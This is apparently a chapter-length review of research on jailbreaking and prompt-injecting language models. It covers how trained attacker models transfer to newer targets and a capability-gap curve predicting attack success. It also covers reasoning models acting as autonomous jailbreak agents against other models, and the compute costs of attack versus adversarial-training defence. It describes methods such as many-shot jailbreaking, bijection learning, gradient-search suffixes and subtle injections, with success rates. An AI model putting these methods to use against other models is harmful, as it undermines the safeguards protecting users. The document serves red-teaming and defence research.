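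### Whether trained attackers work on newer targets

Panfilov and colleagues write that attackers trained against one target "often transfer poorly to newer targets". One of the two works they cite for this is *The Jailbreak Cookbook*, a 2025 guide by Havaei and colleagues. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the guide found that TAP, a relative of PAIR that needs no training, was more effective than AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that accumulates strategies. That is a reason to prefer TAP, but comparing the two attacks with each other doesn't show how well either one works on newer models.

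The other work appears to be *AmpleGCG-Plus* by Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024), an improved version of *AmpleGCG*. They trained the attacker on strings that had broken four open models from 2023, then tried up to 200 strings per request on OpenAI's models. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% of those to GPT-4 and 18% of those to GPT-4o.

The attack transferred poorly to OpenAI's stronger models, whether or not they were newer. It did far better on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It also did no worse on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, than on GPT-4. With 50 requests per model, the difference between 12% and 18% is only three requests. Kumar and colleagues themselves emphasise that GPT-4o remained about as vulnerable as GPT-4.

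In a similar study, *Jailbreak Mimicry* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to disguise harmful requests, using 529 examples that had worked on GPT-OSS-20B. It then sent the same 200 attack texts to four models. The attacks succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, 79.5% on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3 was more vulnerable than GPT-4 despite being a year newer, although Llama 3's figure includes harmful responses that a filter deleted after the model had written them.

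Comparing successive releases from the same developer shows more clearly how well older attacks work on newer models. Yin and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Muse-Spark. The table shows the share of test cases in which an attacker succeeded within ten attempts.

| Attacker's last training target | Muse-Spark-1.2 | Muse-Spark-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 82.3% | 73.9% |

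From one Muse version to the next, the success rate fell by over a third for the attacker that had never trained on a Muse model and by about a tenth for the one that had trained on the older version. The second attacker's skill mostly carried over, even though training closely on one target might have produced tricks that work only on that target. These figures allow ten attempts, which hides some of the loss. In single attempts, the second attacker's success rate fell from 61.9% to 45.4%.

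Attack success fell more between two generations of OpenAI's Luna models. An attacker trained on GPT-5.6-Luna and then GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 93.8% of cases on GPT-5.6-Luna, but in 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna. It had trained only on cases where the target used GitHub, a code-sharing site, and most of the drop was on other tasks. Its success fell from 96.1% to 80.0% on GitHub cases and from 87.8% to 15.0% on shopping tasks. Reusing the attacker only on familiar tasks would therefore greatly underestimate how much less effective it had become.

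Even so, the trained attacker did much better on GPT-6-Luna than the benchmark's standard injection and the same attacker model before training, which both scored 0%. An old trained attacker can therefore remain useful after stored attack text has stopped working.

Training an automated attack on varied targets may help it work on unfamiliar models. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) tested several automated attacks on small open models that they had not trained against. Jailbreak-R1 did well across them, which the paper attributes to its training on a range of targets. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a program learned which combinations of tactics to request from an attacker model. It still did better than choosing tactics at random when moved between Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B without further learning. Neither experiment followed a series of releases, but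 both suggest that some weaknesses are common to many models.

### Small attackers against large targets

The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained has only 4 billion parameters and is far less capable in general than the models it broke. It is what researchers sometimes call an investigator agent, a small model trained to draw out a particular behaviour from another model. Panfilov and colleagues, who predict an attacker's success from its score on a general benchmark, acknowledge that such agents are an important exception to the idea that a weak attacker must fail against a strong target. Training can make a model much better at attacking without raising that score.

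A small model may be able to write effective jailbreaks without being trained against the target. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes an attack that uses LLaDA 8B, a language model that can fill in a gap anywhere in a text. The researchers supply the beginning of a compliant answer and let the model fill in a request that could have led to it. These jailbreaks succeeded on 53% of harmful goals against GPT-5. The next best automated method, which makes many random changes to a request, succeeded on 13%.

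These results weaken the case for always using the newest model as the attacker. A general-purpose model plans and writes better, but a specialised one can make up for that with training or a more suitable design. The specialised attacker will then need more training whenever its targets change enough.

### What retraining costs

Yin and colleagues say they couldn't afford to train an attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust and expensive model in its family, though they don't report what retraining costs. Most of the cost is for the target's responses, because reinforcement learning needs a great many of them. *JailMeter*, by comparison, trained its 7-billion-parameter judge on a single graphics processor. Using an existing attacker on a new target avoids the cost of retraining, and on Sol this succeeded in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts.

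A test that takes little compute can show whether retraining an attacker on a new model is likely to work. Before each stage of training, Yin and colleagues sent the existing attacker's injections to the next target model, with ten attempts at each of 180 tasks. An attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times against GPT-5.6-Terra, and training it directly on Terra then achieved almost nothing. After an intermediate stage on GPT-5.6-Luna, it succeeded against Terra at least once on 11 of the 180 tasks (6.1%). Those successes were enough for training on Terra to raise its success rate to 45.0% on the full benchmark.

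The finished attacker succeeded against Sol at least once on 16.7% of the same GitHub tasks. It would therefore start a Sol stage in a better position than it started the Terra stage, so spending more money would probably produce a stronger attack.

The injections' styles suggest why the intermediate stage was necessary. The attacker trained on the weak GPT-4o-mini wrote conspicuous commands that contradicted the user, which robust models have learned to reject. When trained against stronger targets, it learned to write subtler text that seemed compatible with the user's request. More training on GPT-4o-mini would probably not have changed its style much, because the commands already worked there.

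Most of the reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) trains an attacker in two stages. The first collects a large set of attack prompts, and the second fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on those that work. For a new target, the researchers retested the old prompts, kept the ones that still worked and repeated only the second stage. The adapted attacker did significantly better than the original. This shortcut would also fail if the new target resisted all the old prompts.

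*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) points out that attackers tailored to one target need seed data, several training stages and engineering work, as well as computing time.

### Attacks that need a capable target

Some attacks can become more effective as targets improve, even if nobody changes the attack. They rely on abilities that weaker models lack.

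Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2024, fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and the target model tends to continue the pattern. Panfilov and colleagues report that the attack's success follows a power law in the number of examples, so a model that can read longer prompts gives the attacker space for more examples. Bijection learning, also from 2024, teaches the target a made-up code within the prompt, then makes the harmful request in that code. A model that can't learn the code can't answer the request, even if its safety training is poor.

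The success of such an attack depends on two probabilities: that the target can follow the instructions, and that it does not refuse once it has followed them. Here is an invented example:

| Target | Can follow the code | Does not refuse | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small old model | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Large old model | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Large new model | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

Comparing only the first two models suggests that more capable models are more vulnerable, while comparing only the last two suggests the opposite. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the work on bijection learning found both effects. More capable models refused more consistently, while weaker ones often failed to produce anything harmful.

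*JailMeter* includes other attacks that depend on the target following complicated instructions. CodeChameleon, for example, scrambles the request and supplies a program for unscrambling it. Larger models could be more susceptible to such attacks than small ones, but success rates still fell overall from older to newer models. So in these two families, at least for published methods, models' improvement at refusing seems to have more than offset their improvement at following an attack's instructions.

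The results could change for attacks that need an ability current models are only beginning to acquire. Rerunning old attacks on newer models would probably miss these, since researchers tend to publish attacks that already work and discard those that confuse every model available at the time.

### Patching, safety training and general capability

An old attack may fail on a new model because the developer trained the model on that specific attack, improved its safety training more broadly, or made it more capable in general and so better at understanding what the user wants. The cause matters to an attacker because training on one attack leaves a slightly different attack usable, while the other two changes may stop a whole class of attacks.

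Replaying the same texts on successive releases, as *JailMeter* did, can't distinguish these explanations, because new models usually differ from old ones in all three respects. It helps to test newly written attacks alongside the old ones. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the hand-written jailbreaks became less effective while newly generated ones kept working. This suggests patching, or at least safety training that covered only familiar prompts, since a broad improvement in safety should have made both kinds less effective.

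Researchers can isolate the effect of safety training by applying it to a model and changing nothing else. Kumar and colleagues tested an attacker that broke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 95 of 100 requests, using 200 strings for each. They then added circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The same attacker failed on all 100 requests and succeeded on 10 of a larger set of 520. Greater general capability can't explain the change, because the underlying model was the same. However, this was a small model from 2023, and the attacker had not been trained against the defence.

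The role of general capability is harder to establish. After excluding four unusually robust Llama models, Panfilov and colleagues found that a target's score on a general benchmark explained 83% of the variation in its vulnerability. Davies found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance among the models that the UK institute tested. He reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, and he credits such improvements to investment in safeguards.

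The two results don't necessarily conflict. Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers with at most 25 attempts per request, and gave every target the same safety instructions. The institute tests models with their developers' own safeguards, and its experts can work for hours. A more capable target may be good at resisting a quick attack by a weaker model, but no better at resisting a determined expert unless its developer has also worked on safeguards. The 83% doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because developers of more capable models may also do more safety training. The four Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues excluded show that safety training can make a large difference by itself.

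A model's capability depends partly on how much it thinks before acting, which can be changed without retraining. Yin and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Terra at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and their attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6% of cases respectively. More thinking lowered the attacker's success rate slightly, but far less than the change from one model generation to the next. This suggests that newer models are more robust mostly because of their training, though it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

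To find out whether a defence works beyond the attacks it was trained on, testers need an attacker that the developer hasn't trained against. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Sol on attacks from its own attacker, which now succeeds with only 0.05% of its direct injections on that model. Yin and colleagues' attacker had never trained on Sol, yet it succeeded in 2.9% of single attempts. The test cases differ, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI's figure alone would overstate Sol's robustness to someone else's attacker.

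## Controlled pairings of attacker and target models

Panfilov and colleagues paired their 22 fine-tuned attackers with 29 targets of different families, sizes and abilities, making more than 600 pairs. Replaying old attacks on new models changes only the target, but these pairs vary the attacker too, so they also show how new attackers do against new targets.

The attackers ran four model-driven attacks that imitate human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had up to 25 attempts to elicit each of 50 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench collection. The success rate here is the share of behaviours that an attacker elicited at least once.

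Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attackers succeeded more often, stronger targets resisted better, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They tested over 600 pairs, but each model appears in many of them. An attacker that is unusually good for its general ability raises the success rate in all of its pairs, so the evidence about what makes a good attacker is closer to 22 observations than to 600.

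### The capability-gap curve

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. They converted each score *p* to log-odds, written logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while going from 0.90 to 0.95, which halves the errors, adds 0.75.

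The capability gap is the difference between the two models:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

It is positive when the attacker is more capable, zero when the two are equal and negative when the target is ahead. The predicted success rate then follows from

logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *b* determines how often the attack succeeds when the gap is zero, and *k* determines how quickly success changes with the gap. Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve to each target separately, with median values of *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With these values, each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

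If the attacker and the target both score 0.62, the gap is zero and the log-odds of success are −0.79, or a success rate of about 31%. If a better target scores 0.80 and the attacker stays the same, the gap becomes 0.49 − 1.39 = −0.90, the log-odds fall to 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 = −2.34, and the success rate drops to about 9%. Replacing the attacker with a model that also scores 0.80 closes the gap and brings the success rate back to 31%.

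The table extends this example to four invented generations of models. All the percentages come from the median curve.

| Score of the newest models | First attacker against newest target | Previous generation's attacker against newest target | Newest attacker against newest target | Newest attacker against first target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 31% | – | 31% | 31% |
| 0.72 | 17% | 17% | 31% | 50% |
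| 0.80 | 9% | 17% | 31% | 68% |
| 0.86 | 4% | 18% | 31% | 82% |

If the curve is right, an attack that always uses the newest model keeps pace in the sense that its success rate against the newest targets stays level. For that rate to rise, the attacker would have to improve faster than the target in log-odds. Against a target that scores 0.80, for example, the attacker would need a score of about 0.86 to succeed half the time.

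In Dynamic Deceptor's main experiments, the model attacks itself, so the gap is always zero. The curve therefore gives no reason to expect Sultana and colleagues' attack to become more effective just because a better model fills every role.

In the last column, the target stays the same, but the success rate against it rises from 31% to 82% because the attackers improve. For anyone still using an old model, a robustness score measured at its release would therefore greatly overstate how well it resists newer attackers. Developers can add filters around an old model on their own servers, but they can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

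The table also shows that an attacker who is always one generation behind the target can maintain a constant success rate, though a lower one than an attacker as capable as the target. Many attackers may be in this position, because removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning generally requires access to its weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the estimated lag between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. If the lag stays constant and models improve at a steady pace, the success rate of an attacker limited to open models should also stay constant. If the lag keeps narrowing, the success rate should rise towards that of equally matched models, which is one realistic way the attacker could gain faster than the target.

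The predicted success rate falls gradually as the target catches up with and overtakes the attacker. It drops from 68% at a gap of +0.90 to 31% at zero and 9% at −0.90, so the larger fall in percentage points comes before the target pulls ahead. As the target's lead grows, success becomes rare, and a tester with only 50 behaviours may have just a few successes to learn from.

### Safety training and the level of the curve

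To get from 31% to 9% in the example, we have to assume that the new target has about the same *k* and *b* as the old one. Panfilov and colleagues fitted each curve to one target and many attackers, so *k* describes what happens when the attacker changes, not when the target does.

This has some support, since benchmark scores explained most of the variation in vulnerability among the targets other than the four early Llama models. But those four had lower curves, so a developer can evidently lower *b* by safety training without making the model more capable.

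Suppose safety training lowers *b* from −0.79 to −2 in a target that scores 0.80. An attacker with the same score would then succeed about 12% of the time instead of 31%. To get back to 31%, it would need a score of about 0.89. So upgrading the attacker to match each new target keeps the success rate steady only while safety training is no more effective in new models than it was in old ones.

Later Llama releases lost that advantage, so *b* can also move in the other direction. An attacker who had failed on an early Llama could have done well on a more capable successor. The curve is therefore a weak guide to a single developer's next release. It better describes the average across many models, if developers keep putting about the same effort into safety.

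The value of *b* also depends on the task. The median curve would put an attacker that trails its target below 31%, but in *EvoHarmBench* an older attacker reached 73% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jian and colleagues' attacker only had to make the target overlook a harmful post, whereas a jailbreak has to make the target produce harmful material. The 31% and 9% figures come from 50 HarmBench behaviours with at most 25 attempts each, so there is no reason to expect the same rates for a spam filter or an agent that reads email.

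The number of attempts also matters a great deal. If all behaviours were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 9% success rate in 25 attempts would reach about 31% in 100. Quadrupling the attempts would then make up for the whole difference between a score of 0.62 and one of 0.80. In practice the gain would be smaller, because behaviours differ in difficulty. Still, a curve measured at 25 attempts is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can make thousands would succeed.

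Attacks that need a capable target may show the opposite trend. *Endless jailbreaks with bijection learning* (2024) reports that its attack was more effective against stronger models, in tests that included GPT and Claude models. The four attacks that Panfilov and colleagues used depend on persuasion in ordinary language, so their results may not extend to other kinds of attack.

### What makes a model a good attacker

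The curve uses MMLU-Pro, an exam in subjects such as law and physics, as a proxy for how well a model can persuade another model and how well it can notice attempts to persuade it. The exam tests neither skill, but the proxy works because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. It can still fail for a particular model, as it does for small trained attackers.

Panfilov and colleagues found that, among MMLU-Pro subjects, attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in the social sciences. A plausible reason is that persuasion depends on understanding how people respond to arguments, and language models respond somewhat similarly because they learned from human text. Panfilov and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. UK AISI reports that models are becoming more persuasive.

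I would not put much weight on the difference between subjects, though.

The scores are closely related, in that a model that does well in psychology usually does well in chemistry too, and with only 22 attackers a few unusual models could change the order. The result also fits the choice of attacks, since the four attacks work by persuasion and should favour persuasive models. An attack that uses code or ciphers might favour models that are good at mathematics.

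The judge mattered less than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable judges were better at selecting successful attempts but did not improve the attempts themselves, even though the attacker revises its prompts based on the judge's scores.

A better judge helps an attacker who can submit only one of the 25 prompts to the real system and must choose which, but it adds little for an attacker who can submit all 25. The finding suggests that an attacker updating an attack should first replace the model that writes the prompts.

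Using a single benchmark also becomes a problem as models approach a perfect score. An attacker at 0.90 and a target at 0.92 differ by two percentage points, which could come from a change in question wording. On the log-odds scale, that difference lowers the predicted success rate from 31% to 23%, while a difference between 0.50 and 0.52 would lower it only to 28%. Errors in the answer key make this worse, because they prevent even a perfect model from scoring 1. For the strongest models, the curve would need a harder benchmark, with new values of *k* and *b*.

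### The forecast for human red-teamers

Developers rely heavily on people to find weaknesses in their models, but people do not improve with each model release. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers of fixed capability, including humans, may become ineffective against future models. They describe red-teaming as becoming a weak-to-strong problem, in which the tester is less capable than the model being tested.

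Suppose a skilled red-teamer is equivalent to an attacker model with a score of 0.90. The curve implies that the red-teamer would succeed on 31% of behaviours against a target that also scores 0.90, and on 11% against a target that scores 0.95. If the forecast is right, a human team finding few weaknesses in a new model is weaker evidence of the model's safety than it seems, because the team would have found few even if there were many.

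Placing a person on the model scale by their exam score is doubtful, because a professional red-teamer may do badly on chemistry questions and still be an excellent attacker. We could instead infer their place on the scale from their attack results. A red-teamer who obtained 90% of the behaviours from a target at 0.80 would be as strong as an attacker model at about 0.96, whatever their exam score. This would require people to work under the same conditions as the models, with the same behaviours and at most 25 attempts.

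Real red-teamers have more freedom than that. They can work for hours, learn tricks from one another and try approaches that no instruction mentions. In a red-teaming contest that the company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, participants broke every model many times, for every behaviour in the contest. This is strong evidence that skilled people could still defeat the models of the time. But many people competed for prize money, so the result doesn't show how often one person with 25 attempts would succeed. It also doesn't refute a forecast about models more capable than those in the contest.

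Davies reported that jailbreaking time rose from minutes to hours, which supports the direction of the forecast. But Davies credited the increase to investment in safeguards, so human red-teaming could become much harder for a reason that the gap doesn't measure. The experts also succeeded in the end, though a test with a small fixed number of attempts would probably have recorded a failure.

A red-teamer who uses a language model becomes more capable as that model improves. They might choose the general approach, have the model write hundreds of variants, and then study the promising responses. The forecast therefore applies most directly to people who write every prompt by hand, and it gives human teams a good reason to stop working that way.

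### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers in the grid no longer refused requests, and they followed attack procedures that researchers had designed. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested whether unmodified models could jailbreak other models with less help. Its attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before they answer. The 2026 version appeared in *Nature Communications*.

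Each attacker received a harmful request and one set of instructions, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target. It opened with a greeting, planned its own approach and had no further supervision. The target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to the request. In PAIR, the target sees each revised prompt without the earlier ones.

Hagendorff and colleagues used four attackers, nine targets and 70 harmful requests in seven categories, such as cybercrime and weapons. Three judge models rated every response from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Only a 5 counted as a success, a much stricter standard than not refusing. The judges agreed only moderately, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52.

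The headline result is a success rate of 97.14% "across all model combinations", which means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the success rate of a typical pairing. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success on each request, about 98% of the requests would still succeed in at least one pairing.

The rates for individual attackers are more informative, though each still combines nine targets:

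| Attacker | Requests that succeeded on at least one target |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (13%) |

All four are reasoning models from the first half of 2025, yet the best succeeded on seven times as many requests as the worst. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plans to the target, against its instructions. It also lost track of its role and began steering the conversation towards safe topics. An exam score would reveal little about either fault. The capability gap may predict success well across a wide range of models but poorly rank a few models of similar ability.

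The next table gives the results for seven of the targets, counting a request if any of the four attackers succeeded with it.

| Target | Requests that succeeded for at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 (61%) |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 (34%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 (33%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 (3%) |

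General capability doesn't explain this order. DeepSeek-V3 is a stronger model than Llama 3.1 70B, but it complied with nearly three times as many requests. Differences between developers seem to matter more. Claude 4 Sonnet refused in about half of its responses and DeepSeek-V3 in 4%. In the curve, these targets have very different values of *b*.

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each request directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, the worst target on this measure, gave a response with the maximum score to only 3 of the 70. The conversations clearly made a difference, but the comparison exaggerates it. For each request, a target had one chance to fail in the control and 40 in the main experiment, where it gave ten responses to each of four attackers. Sending every plain request 40 times would have been a fairer control, because Chouldechova and colleagues often obtained harmful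 responses just by repeating a request.

Responses to direct requests also poorly predicted which targets would resist conversational attacks. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average harm score in the direct-request control, yet it was by far the most resistant target in conversation.

### Whether better reasoning causes an "alignment regression"

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that their results reveal an "alignment regression", in which models that become better at reasoning and planning also become better at undermining the safety training of other models, so each new generation could weaken the protections of earlier ones. The last column of the table of invented generations illustrates this with a fixed target and increasingly capable attackers. In Panfilov and colleagues' grid, more capable attackers did better against the same targets, which supports the argument.

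Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment can't show the trend, since all four attackers belong to one generation. All four are also reasoning models, so we can't tell how much the private scratchpad contributed. The same instructions might have worked nearly as well with an ordinary chat model. Researchers could test this by running one model against the same targets with its reasoning switched on and off.

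The regression also concerns older targets, so it doesn't show whether new models are becoming easier to attack. The results give no sign that they are. Attacks succeeded on 24 requests against OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, compared with 43 against GPT-4o, released a year earlier. They succeeded on only 2 against Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest targets. Reasoning may help a target detect where a conversation is heading, just as it helps an attacker plan one. These are single comparisons between models that differ in many ways, but they are consistent with the grid's finding that targets improve too.

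The attack also relies partly on human design, although it is described as "autonomous". The attackers' instructions list eight persuasion strategies, recommend gradual escalation and explain how to respond to refusals. Hagendorff and colleagues refined these instructions through extensive pretesting. The attackers mostly used the listed strategies and showed little creativity beyond them. They used flattery or rapport-building in 85% of cases and an educational or research setting in 69%. If developers train their models to resist these strategies, a newer attacker will have to find others by itself, and this experiment gives little evidence that the models of 2025 could do so.

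The attackers' own safety training also interfered. Once the target had begun to produce harmful material, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue, despite instructions to do so. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Stopping after a success does not lower the success rate as Hagendorff and colleagues define it, but it limits how much harmful material an attacker would obtain.

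Hagendorff and colleagues recommend training models to refuse to act as jailbreak agents, much as GPT-5.5 resisted most of the rewriting requests in *EvoHarmBench*. The capability-gap curve predicts that a renewed attack will keep succeeding at the same rate. Where refusal training works, mainly people who can remove a model's refusals can achieve that rate, and they have to wait for an open model of the same strength.

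## Measurements of attack and defence computing effort

The capability-gap curve predicts how often an attacker succeeds within 25 attempts, but not how much computing those attempts take. An attack could work as often on a new model as on an old one and still need ten times as much computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies immediately and the other only on the tenth request, but a test that allows ten attempts counts both as broken.

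Security researchers call the computing needed to break a system its work factor. For language models, they can estimate it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* FLOPs, and computing gradients adds about twice that. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 3.5 trillion FLOPs (3.5 TFLOPs) to write 250 tokens.

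If an attack's success rate holds steady but the attack needs more computing power over time, it keeps pace only for attackers whose computing power also grows. Defenders use computing power too, mostly for training, so it matters whether attackers' or defenders' needs grow faster.

### Model size, attack effort and adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the computing effort of attack and defence across a wide range of model sizes. They used Pythia, a family of models all trained on the same data, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the more capable Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers, for example to detect spam or judge whether a film review is positive. Even tiny models can do these tasks, and a wrong label clearly counts as a success for the attacker.

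The three attacks each add a short string to the end of the text. RandomToken tries random strings. BEAST builds a string token by token, keeping the seven best candidates at each step. The third, a gradient search introduced by Zou and colleagues, is the strongest.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the gradient search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of identifying the longer of two words.

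Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, and here larger models consistently resisted attacks better. They attribute this to the safety training the models had already received.

The attack success rate rose smoothly as attackers used more compute. On most tasks, larger models were harder to attack when the attacker's compute was a fixed share of the compute used for the model's original training (pretraining).

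Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attack. In each round, they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 clean and attacked examples. They attacked the current version of the model each time, which adapted the attack strings to what it had already learned. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%.

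Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more computing, because both the training and the search for new attacks involve running the model. The total computing was still higher for larger models.

### The offence–defence slope

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after a defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. They plotted this on logarithmic scales, where a straight line with slope *s* means that

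attack compute needed = *K* × (defence compute)^*s*.

A slope of 1 means that when the defender doubles its compute, the attacker must also double its compute to keep the same success rate. Every model studied had a slope below 1, so the attacker needed less than a doubling. The main results don't include exact slopes, so the table uses an invented slope of 0.5.

| Defender's compute | Attacker's compute for the same success rate |
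|---|---|
| 1× | 1× |
| 2× | 1.4× |
| 4× | 2× |
| 100× | 10× |

The defender can still have the advantage when the slope is below 1, because the defence figure covers training the model once, while the attack figure covers one input. Suppose the defender uses 1,000 units of compute and each attack takes 1 unit. A spammer who needs 10,000 separate attacks then uses 10,000 units. If the defender increases training compute to 4,000 units, the compute per attack doubles and the spammer needs 20,000. The defender has added 3,000 units and the spammer 10,000. This advantage shrinks if one string works on many messages, because the spammer then has fewer strings to compute.

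*K* tended to rise with model size. Suppose a defender moves to a larger model that doubles *K* and also doubles the compute used for adversarial training. With a slope of 0.5, the attacker needs 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much computing, which exceeds the defender's twofold increase. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that defence could gain the advantage in the long run if the trend continues, although attackers had it at every model size they studied. This comparison counts only adversarial training, and the defender also needs more computing to pretrain and run the larger model.

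*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives some support to this suggestion. Canale preregistered a method and decision rule, then reanalysed the public Pythia data to find how the amount of adversarial training required changes with model size. The training had to hold the success rate of a 128-step gradient search to at most 10%, without much loss of accuracy on ordinary text. For spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the defence compute required grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78).

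A model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute rises in proportion to size in this family, so defence compute fell as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponents for three other tasks were also below 1, between 0.35 and 0.49.

Canale's exponent is easy to confuse with Howe and colleagues' slope. The slope measures how much more computing effort an attacker needs as adversarial training increases on a fixed model, so a value below 1 favours the attacker. Canale's exponent measures how the computing effort of defence grows with model size when the attack's number of steps and success rate are fixed. A value below 1 favours the defender, because defence then takes a shrinking share of a computing budget that grows with the model.

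A 128-step search takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, because every step runs the model. If the necessary adversarial training takes only four times as much, the compute needed for attack grows faster with model size than the compute needed for this defence.

The training procedure may have made the larger models look better, though. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for the small models and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but their exponent was too uncertain to be useful, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

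Canale's data cover only one kind of attack, on classifiers that are tiny by current standards, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models or the safety of AI assistants. Canale also proves that if the total computing effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates. In that case, a fit to small models would underestimate how quickly the effort rises for large ones.

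### Attacks from outside the training loop

Training a defender against an attacker that keeps adapting has a standard mathematical form. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

min over *f* of E[ max over *t* in *T* of Loss(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*) ].

Here *f* is the defending model, *x* is an input, *y* is its correct output, and *T* is the set of changes the attacker may make to the input. The attacker looks for the change that causes the largest error, and the defender adjusts the model to reduce that error. Zaremba and colleagues point out that the defender has to know *T* in advance, but nobody can list every way to rewrite a request without changing its meaning.

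Howe and colleagues' rounds are a simple version of this joint process, in which the search program stays the same but keeps finding new strings. A more ambitious version also trains an attacker model, so that the attacker learns new strategies as the defender improves. Even then, the defender trains only against strategies this attacker finds.

Howe and colleagues tested several attacks that the models had not been trained against. Models trained against the gradient search also resisted the same search run for twice as many steps, as well as BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while the smallest improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the start, no model reliably resisted it, apparently because what the classifiers had learned depended partly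 on the string's position.

Training against a weak attack gave little protection against a strong one. In Canale's reanalysis, the gradient search's success rate never fell below 10% against models trained on RandomToken strings, however long the training lasted. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar problem in a chat model when they compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version trained by reinforcement learning to handle adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. The table shows the share of 200 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps. The templates were eight known ways to disguise a request, such as role-play and encoded text.

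| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Known templates | 86% | 83% |
| Gradient search | 36% | 67% |

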